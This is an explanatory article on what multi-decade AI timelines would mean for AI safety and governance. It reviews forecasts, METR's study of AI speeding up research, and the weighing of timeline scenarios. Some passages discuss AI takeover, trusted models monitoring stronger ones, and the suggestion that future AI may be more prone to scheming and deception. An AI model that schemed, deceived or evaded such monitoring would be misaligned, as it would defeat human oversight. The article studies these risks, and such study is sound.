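# What Multi-Decade AI Timelines Would Change for AI Safety and Governance

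## What is a multi-decade AI timeline, and who expects one?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or of impact on the world. A full forecast is a probability distribution, which gives the chance that this happens by 2030, by 2040 and so on, and the chance that it never happens. Most people quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. But two forecasters who share a median of 2045 can disagree widely about the chance of it happening in the next five years.

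Timelines matter to AI safety (making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control) and AI governance (steering AI through laws, institutions and treaties) because both fields depend on projects that take years to produce results. Someone who expects the decisive events in 2045 might fund a new doctoral programme and start on a treaty from scratch, while someone who expects them in 2028 will hesitate to do either.

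A multi-decade AI timeline puts the median date for full automation about twenty years away or more, which at the end of 2026 means the mid-2040s or later. Full automation is the point at which AI can do nearly all work as well and as cheaply as people. Some forecasters restrict the term to remote work, meaning jobs that a person could do entirely through a computer; the broader definition also requires capable robots. Automated AI research, where AI systems do the research that improves AI with little or no human labour, could come much sooner than full automation. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It might last months or many years, and a forecaster can consistently expect it to start late but proceed quickly.

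### Different events, different dates

Much of the apparent disagreement over timelines is between people who are dating different milestones. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, notes that changing the definition can double or triple the median for anyone with a timeline of a few years. Her test for the full automation of AI research is whether the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25%, a threshold she concedes is arbitrary. So she splits the automation of any sector into three stages. At "adequacy", AIs could make some progress without people, however slowly. At "parity", removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", productivity would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders a computer. In April 2026 she thought AI research had probably not reached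 even adequacy, expected it to do so within a couple of years, and guessed that parity would follow a couple of years after that. She dates the same stages separately for AI production (the chips, factories and power plants), which gives six dates in total.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses its own series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The last milestone, and the only one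 that comes close to full automation, is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

Some forecasts are for events much weaker than full automation, and their dates can sound alarming out of context. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output to project how often models will do acceptable work. If recent trends persist, their success rate on most tasks that involve text will reach 88–97% by 2030, counting any result of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success. That projection is compatible with full automation in 2050, because an employer who wants to do without staff also needs the remaining cases done, and usually needs better than the minimum quality. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, illustrates the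 problem with a rule of thumb from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Of the tasks at a difficulty where a model succeeds half the time, it will complete about a third every time, a third some of the time, and a third never, so more attempts help only with the middle group.

Adoption is a further step. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. His view of the economy is compatible with the AI Futures Project's view of progress in the laboratory. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz also considers the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Economists rarely date this event, but it is arguably the real deadline for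 safety work, and it could come well before full automation.

### Erdil's case for twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about twenty years until remote work is fully automated, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten. Because no benchmark measures whether AI can replace a remote worker, he compared the AI industry's revenue, using the chipmaker Nvidia's as a gauge, with the wages paid for remote-capable work worldwide, which he put at roughly $20 trillion a year. He found that growth at a constant percentage rate would close the gap in seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow. Internet companies' revenues doubled every year on average through the 1990s but have doubled at most twice since, after inflation, and Nvidia's growth since early 2023 already looked closer to linear than exponential. In the path he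 found most plausible, the growth rate fell by about 30% with each doubling.

Short timelines could still prove right if there is a software-only singularity, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own software, and the improved software does even better research, all on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Erdil gave a tenfold acceleration of this sort about a 10% chance over the following decade. He argued that a researcher's job is messier than writing code and reasoning about results, and that new ideas need experiments, which need computing power. He also doubted that AI workers could run on little computation. Computers beat people by a factor of billions at arithmetic, but by less than ten at the kind of independent online research that AI agents were doing in early 2025, so he assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computation as the brains it replaced.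 He roughly estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^25 operations a second, while Nvidia's data-centre chips performed about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024. Twenty more years of falling prices, together with $10 trillion a year of spending, would bring the chip total to about 10^26.

The revenue argument is more fragile than Erdil allowed. He wrote that any slowdown would yield a multi-decade timeline, but with seven or eight annual doublings to go, a slowdown would add only three or four years if the growth rate fell by 10% per doubling instead of 30%. Revenue growth has not slowed so far. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI developers by revenue, together reached an annualised $100 billion by July 2026. Fifteen months earlier, Erdil had put the whole industry's revenue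 in the low tens of billions. He had also expected revenue per chip to stay flat or fall for the rest of the decade, but Wiblin reports that the rent on an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half in roughly the first seven months after AI agents took off in December 2025. Still, fifteen months is a short period, and the internet boom looked similar before it ended.

Erdil, who made the case for multi-decade timelines, has since shortened his own. In late 2023, *AI Timelines*, by Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, compared medians for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's thirteen and Erdil's forty, which put Erdil's in the 2060s. By April 2025 his estimate was twenty years, or about 2045. He now works at Google DeepMind, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median for "full automation" as 2040,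 without specifying whether that means remote work or all work. That is fourteen years away, so his timeline is no longer multi-decade by the definition above. In the same conversation, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10–20%, higher than the chance he had earlier given a comparable event within ten years.

### The expert panel

The clearest holders of a multi-decade timeline at the end of 2026 are the members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 wave, in which the panel considered artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as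 a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

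The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds somewhere in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly. Under the question's definition, AGI exists once more than half the panel agree that it does, and they may take a while to agree. Full automation as defined here would come later still if costs had to fall from five times a human wage to match it.

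The panel still expects AI to have large effects within a couple of decades. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity did, and another 35% chance that it will matter more, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

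### The November 2026 shift towards 2027

The panel's dates are around mid-century, but the forecasters with the shortest timelines revised their forecasts sharply in November 2026. Most of them cite the same study, in which a small team from METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

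The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

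Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the pace of AI progress really has doubled, individual researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate and overall progress doubles, efficiency has to improve at roughly two to three times its old pace. Finding those improvements takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of the gain, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, though this figure is very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speedup.

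In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their simple extrapolations of recent trends put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The change was abrupt. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before, and even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven acceleration by November. They have some possible explanations for the miss but no firm conclusion. The model needed correcting after such a miss, but the miss is also a reason to be less confident about the following twelve months.

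Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind about what they implied. His most important objection concerns the step after automated research. METR's evidence is about AI speeding up AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly turn itself into an AI that is superhuman at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence either way on that step, so someone could accept the doubling and still keep a median in the 2040s.

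He also questions how much of the doubling AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In one model he uses, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. Against the twelvefold self-reports, he calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli converts that to a speed-up of about 1.3, and he thinks the true figure is a little higher.

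That dispute will be hard for outsiders to settle while the evidence stays redacted. The point about the missing step does not depend on the dispute, and it matters more for multi-decade timelines. As Lorica notes, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a year of faster AI research does not amount to automating accountancy or management.

Other forecasts fall in between. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Before METR's report came out, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about double the previous figure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he had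 spent much of the previous eighteen months stressing how poorly models learn on the job.

### How forecasters have done so far

Todd scored forecasts, including his own, against about eighteen months of AI progress. His main finding is that nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such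 a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

This should move a reader's dates earlier, though it is hard to know by how much. The misses were on benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer or a customer can pay for partial help. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Evidence on messier work is thin and less favourable to AI. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI system had managed for two months by the summer of 2026. The system had hired two baristas and dealt with the Swedish authorities, but it had also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Nobody has a good measure of whether AI is improving faster or slower at that kind of job than at coding. Forecasters who think it is improving faster will lean towards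 2030, while those who think it is improving more slowly can still defend 2050.

Forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks named forecasters using one rough definition. Several of them moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone on the list who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The trend toward shorter timelines is clearer over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, though none of the forecasts looked especially reliable.

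As forecasts have moved earlier, "long" has come to mean fewer years. In late 2023, Cotra's timeline of thirteen years was the middle position of three, and Erdil's forty was the long one. Three years later, Erdil is the sceptic in a conversation with Kokotajlo with a timeline of fourteen years. Wiblin, who in July 2026 still saw a very real chance of a slower transition lasting into the mid-2030s, remarked that even long timelines had become ridiculously short, and gave 2036 as his example of a late arrival.

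## How would the world and its risks differ if full automation came in the 2040s?

A later date would give people more time to prepare, but it would also change what they need to prepare for. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI systems take over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill wrote it for Forethought, which studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go, and they describe it as a rough note.

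| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably the US, perhaps through a newer company or a government project, but China has a substantial chance | The US and China are about equally likely |
| Spread of AI | Limited outside the software industry | Nearly a decade of use at today's level or higher | Deep in the economy and society for some time |
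| Takeoff | Rapid, mainly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still, perhaps with a long period of human-level AI labour |
| Governments | Little use of AI, no major US spending on safety research, no binding treaty | Used to AI and better able to adopt new systems | More warning, and more knowledge to draw on |

All three dates are for automated AI research, so someone who expects full automation in the 2040s might have either of the later scenarios in mind. If AI took over AI research in 2035 and needed ten more years to master everything else, people would live through a long transition. According to *Not all short timelines are created equal*, many people who worry little about AI catastrophe probably expect something similar, with human-level AI arriving soon and the real world changing very slowly afterward.

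Governments have already done more than the 2027 scenario might suggest. On 12 June 2026, less than five months after Taylor and MacAskill published their note, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. In a survey finished shortly before the suspension, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). By 2045, officials would probably have had a decade or more of practice with such restrictions.

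The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure that the world would be better prepared if automation came later. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he points out that nine years ago there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design behind them. Another nine years could change the core technology again. By then, a burst bubble might have wiped out today's leading companies, and China might have its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, where most of the West's advanced chips are made. Ord thinks unemployment could be in double digits by 2035, with public feeling about AI strong enough to make very different regulation possible. But people who warn about AI catastrophe may have lost influence by then, because so many years will have passed without the changes they predicted.

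### Why a late arrival probably means a slow takeoff

Taylor and MacAskill expect a late takeoff to be slow, partly because the same difficulty would make it both late and slow. If each improvement in AI turns out to need much more money, computing power or research than people now expect, AI will take longer to reach human level and longer to go far beyond it.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* was an early attempt to model takeoff from computing power and algorithms. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them. His central assumption was that training human-level AI with 2020's algorithms would take 10^36 operations, which gave a 25% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year. With a requirement of 10^31 operations, the chance rose to 40%. He found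 it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years without raising the requirement to at least 10^38. The link between the training requirement and takeoff speed is fairly loose in his model, since cutting the requirement by a factor of 100,000 added only fifteen percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year.

The order in which AI takes over different kinds of work also matters. AI can speed up its own progress by improving its software, designing better chips, or helping to manufacture more of them. Software changes can take effect quickly, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Taylor and MacAskill expect AI to take over the faster kinds of work earlier. If better software is enough to drive a takeoff by itself, the takeoff will come early and move fast. If software progress stalls, takeoff has to wait until AI can do much of the work of designing and making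 chips, and its speed is then limited by how quickly factories can be built.

The simulations in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) show the same pattern, but Kokotajlo was not convinced. He suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because the world would have accumulated so much computing power by then. The first methods to reach the threshold would probably also be wasteful, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.

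Researchers call such a stockpile a compute overhang. Concern about it led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the opposite view from Taylor and MacAskill's. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs his reasoning. A takeoff that starts soon is more likely to be slow, because a sudden advance would have few spare chips to use. By 2045, on Erdil's path, the world's chips would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains together. If someone then found a method that needed no more computing power than the brain does, the existing chips could in principle run the equivalent of about eighty billion people.

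Steven Byrnes expects a discovery of roughly this kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that superintelligence will come from a different algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, and never from language models. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train it to human level. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might then take zero to thirty person-years of research. He roughly guesses that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, so this takeoff could come as late as 2050 and still catch everyone unprepared.

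Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough. His main evidence that a new AI algorithm could is that the brain already works and nobody knows how. He also expected language models to help find the algorithm only in the way that ordinary research software does. METR's findings at Anthropic are in tension with that expectation. If language models are already speeding up AI research substantially, they may find the new algorithm sooner, and it would arrive in a world that already had powerful AI.

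How strongly a late date suggests a slow takeoff therefore depends on the cause of the delay. If AI is late because every step takes a lot of resources, a slow takeoff is a reasonable guess. If it is late because researchers lack one important idea, the takeoff could be very fast once somebody has it. A long ban on large training runs could also lead to a fast takeoff if factories kept making chips in the meantime. Most of the reasons Erdil's essay gives for multi-decade timelines, such as the need for more computing power, concern resources, so people who share his view have more reason to expect a slow takeoff.

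### One-off risks and yearly risks

A slower takeoff would make it less likely that an AI suddenly seizes control from inside one laboratory. Taylor and MacAskill think the most promising defences use weaker, already trusted models to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect important computer systems. These defences work better if each new model is only a little more capable than the last. More years of safety research should also help.

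A small group would also find it harder to use AI to seize power. Taylor roughly estimates that the chance of this happening in the US, if the US dominates AI, falls from 22% in the 2027 scenario to 7% in the 2045 one. But her overall estimate for an extreme concentration of power hardly changes, because she thinks China is more likely to dominate by 2045 and that such a concentration is more likely if it does.

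A takeover or a coup is mainly a danger of the transition. Humanity has to get through the transition once, whenever it comes, so a delay is worthwhile if it makes the transition safer. Engineered pandemics and great-power war can also happen in any year before the transition, so a delay means more years of exposure. Taylor and MacAskill call this kind of danger "state risk". A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 17% over the eighteen years from 2027 to 2045, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all eighteen is 0.99^18, or about 83%.

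Suppose that waiting from 2027 until 2045 would halve the risk of the transition from 20% to 10%, but that each year of waiting carried a risk of its own. Going ahead in 2027 gives an 80% chance of coming through safely. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of reaching 2045 safely is 83%, and the chance of also coming through the transition is 0.83 × 0.90, or 75%. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, waiting gives an 88% chance. The two options are equally safe when the yearly risk is about 0.65%.

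The few available estimates imply that each of the eighteen extra years adds, on average, 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe from other causes, mainly war and bioweapons. Taylor puts that risk at 3% in the 2027 scenario and 5% in the 2045 one, while MacAskill's figures are 1.5% and 4.5%. These figures cover roughly the next century and assume that humanity avoids both AI takeover and extreme concentration of power. Both admit that they are guessing.

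The yearly risk need not stay constant, though. If AI gradually makes it easier to design a pathogen, more people will be able to do so for more years, although governments will also have longer to build defences. Taylor sees no simple relationship between the risk of war and the speed of takeoff. A very fast takeoff might be over before a rival country thought of attacking, and a very slow one would leave time for treaties, so something in between could be the most dangerous. All of this assumes that the transition ends the yearly risk, perhaps because superintelligent AI provides good defences against pandemics or helps countries agree on a stable peace. If it doesn't, people will face those dangers after 2027 either way, and delay adds much less risk.

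### What the expert panel expects

LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel considered two versions of 2030. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
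|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The slow version more closely matches a multi-decade timeline, and the experts think it is about a fifth as risky as the fast one. The 2050 comparison somewhat understates the slow version's risk, because a world that starts slowly may not have reached full automation by then and could still face some of the danger. But the gap is just as wide in 2100, when the transition is more likely to be over. In their written answers, forecasters on both sides of the argument about AI risk gave the same reason for the gap: rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

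The survey also implies a yearly risk in the same range as Taylor's and MacAskill's guesses. In the slow version, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. If that share amounts to a 2% risk, the total risk from all causes would be around 7% by 2100, or about 0.1% a year. This is only approximate, because the 30% and 2% figures are medians of separate answers.

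Smaller disasters look much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the general public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters think it is as likely as not to come by 2035. The experts' two answers imply a risk of about 4% a year, before and after 2035. That steady rate is consistent with a risk that recurs each year. So are the causes forecasters mentioned most, which were AI errors in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks and military systems, since none of them requires AI that can do every job.

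Misuse also grows in both the slow and rapid scenarios for 2030. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even with slow progress, losses would more than double.

Experts in other surveys gave much higher estimates. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that these estimates covered the five years to 2030, and that the experts put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities alone. LEAP's answers imply only about a 15% chance of any kind of AI disaster by 2031. Both surveys used a threshold of $100 billion in losses,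 but the MIT study also counted "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", which could explain much of the difference. LEAP's comparison between slow and rapid progress is probably more useful than either survey's absolute estimates, because the same people answered for both scenarios.

### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control of society without any sudden disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces people in more roles, companies and governments need them less, and voting and consumer choice become weaker checks on institutions. No AI has to plan this, because ordinary competition pushes organisations to use AI where it outperforms people.

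*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the result to a state that lives on oil revenue. Such a state does not depend on taxing its citizens' work, so it has less reason to look after them. The same would be true of a government that raised most of its money from AI. The paper overstates the comparison when it says that most people in countries like Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both are high-income countries. They better illustrate that citizens can be fairly well off and still have little say in government.

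A slow takeoff would stretch this process over many years, with people and AI working side by side for much of that time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that important work could drift away from human values during this stage, well before AI replaces anyone. This could happen if people working with AI assistants outcompete those working alone, but let the assistants shape the values in what they produce.

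Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which people notice, organise and resist. He uses the history of military technology to argue that people still decide whether to use what an invention makes possible. He also thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. With a multi-decade timeline, that expectation could last for twenty years.

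His historical parallels cannot show that resistance would succeed, but a slow transition would improve its chances by giving workers more years to strike, vote and bargain while employers and governments still need them. LEAP's forecasts on democracy are consistent with this. The median expert expected about two authoritarian states among the ten largest economies in 2040, the same number as now. With rapid AI progress, the experts gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more. Gradual disempowerment would probably make up a larger share of the danger in a slow world, mainly because a sudden takeover would be less likely. It is less clear that gradual disempowerment itself would be more likely than in a fast world.

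### Whether later AI would be harder to control

The best argument that a delay could increase the risk of takeover concerns how developers now train AI. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they already understand a good deal about what people value when developers begin training them to behave well. Taylor and MacAskill contrast this with an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft, which would have no such understanding. Jan Leike, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the same comparison and noted that only a few years earlier, training AI on games had looked like the way to AGI.

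The longer full automation takes, the more likely it is that another method will replace the current one. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists six landmarks on the way to today's language models, four of them from 2010 or later. At that rate, AI could go through several more major changes by 2045. Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models.

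But today's AI may already be losing some of this advantage. Since 2024, companies have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, much as the game-playing systems did. Kokotajlo expected it to take up most of the computing power used in training. Human writing might therefore shape a system built in 2027 less than the argument assumes. A model can also understand human values without acting on them.

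Taylor and MacAskill still conclude that AI takeover is less likely on longer timelines. That seems right if full automation comes late because language models improve slowly, since the AI of 2045 would then be developed from today's models and people would have had twenty years to study similar systems. If it comes late because it required a new idea, that idea could both speed up takeoff and replace the reassuring training method.

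## Does work on AI risk achieve more if AI comes soon or late?

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given date. It doesn't account for how likely that date is, so planners need to consider both. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive in the 2040s might still do best to prepare for 2028, if the same year of work would achieve ten times as much in that case. A date's weight is its probability multiplied by its leverage. If each additional hour spent preparing for a date achieves less than the one before, it makes sense to divide effort roughly in proportion to these weights.

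Trevor Levin, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tries this with numbers in *Timelines to what?* (2026). He uses the dates of the decisions that will matter most, rather than the date of an AI milestone. Many of those decisions could come years before or after the milestone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecasts Levin mostly adopts, assigns 15% of the decisions' importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. Levin then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. Rescaled to total 100%, the four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

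These results depend mostly on the multipliers. Levin adapted them from an internal survey on a slightly different question, and he says they could be totally wrong. Milder multipliers of 1.5 and two thirds would give 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%. The multipliers also matter for people with multi-decade timelines. With Levin's multipliers, someone who put only 5% of the importance before 2029 and 75% after 2036 would still spend a quarter of their effort on the years before 2029 and only about 42% on the years after 2036.

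### Two kinds of impact

In Forethought's note on the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, Taylor and MacAskill split leverage into two parts. Takeover impact is the benefit of making AI takeover less likely. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens, because preventing a takeover achieves less if people would go on to ruin the future themselves. Trajectory impact is the benefit of improving the future if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a coup. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

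A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, combines the two. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover, and K the value of a future without one, on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If some action raises P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, the total gain for a given arrival date is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

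The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. Suppose P is 80% and K is 0.2. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. Raising K by 0.01 gains 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. A 0.01 rise in K might be much harder to achieve, though, so trajectory work isn't necessarily four times as good. People who argue that early AI offers more leverage usually look only at how much risk they could remove, but the value of what they would be saving may also depend on when AI arrives.

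### Estimating the value of a future without takeover

Forethought's appendix estimates K for each date. Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the possible value lies in "near-best" futures, and that reaching one requires four things over roughly the next century. First, control of almost all the world's resources must not fall to fewer than twenty people. Second, no other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, can kill everyone or badly damage civilisation. Third, enough influential people must start with values that would lead somewhere very good after careful reflection. Fourth, that reflection must go well, without people fixing their values too early or falling for corrupting ideas, and groups with different values must trade with each other successfully.

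Each probability in the table is conditional on humanity having avoided AI takeover and got past the obstacles in the rows above. The bottom row is the product of the four probabilities.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
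| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reflection and trade go well | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

They leave out a fifth factor, the chance that a future which gets past all four obstacles is near-best, because they have no strong view on how it varies with the date. So only the ratios between the values for different dates mean much.

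Taylor and MacAskill both rate 2035 highest. They calculate that a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. To do as much good as the same effort aimed at 2035, effort aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce takeover risk by 29% or 54% more (31% or 56% without rounding the products used in the calculation). If someone could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would need to cut it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

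The appendix gives Taylor's result for 2045 as 0.14, but her four factors multiply to 0.157. Her 2035 future is therefore worth about 75% more than her 2045 one, not the 93% given in the note. MacAskill's gap hardly changes, at 62% instead of 58%. The correction doesn't change the order of the dates, but it brings 2045 closer to 2027. Taylor's 2027 future is now worth a third more than her 2045 one instead of half more, and MacAskill's 2027 future is worth only 4% more than his 2045 one.

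### What drives the result

Taylor and MacAskill think the pattern arises mainly because a small group might end up with power if AI comes early, and an authoritarian government might if it comes late. Taylor's reasoning for the top row shows most of the risk shifting from the US to China. In 2027 she gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does, which together contribute 19 percentage points of risk. China contributes another 5 points, from a 10% chance of a decisive lead and a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it gets one. In 2045 the US contributes only 2 points and China 25.

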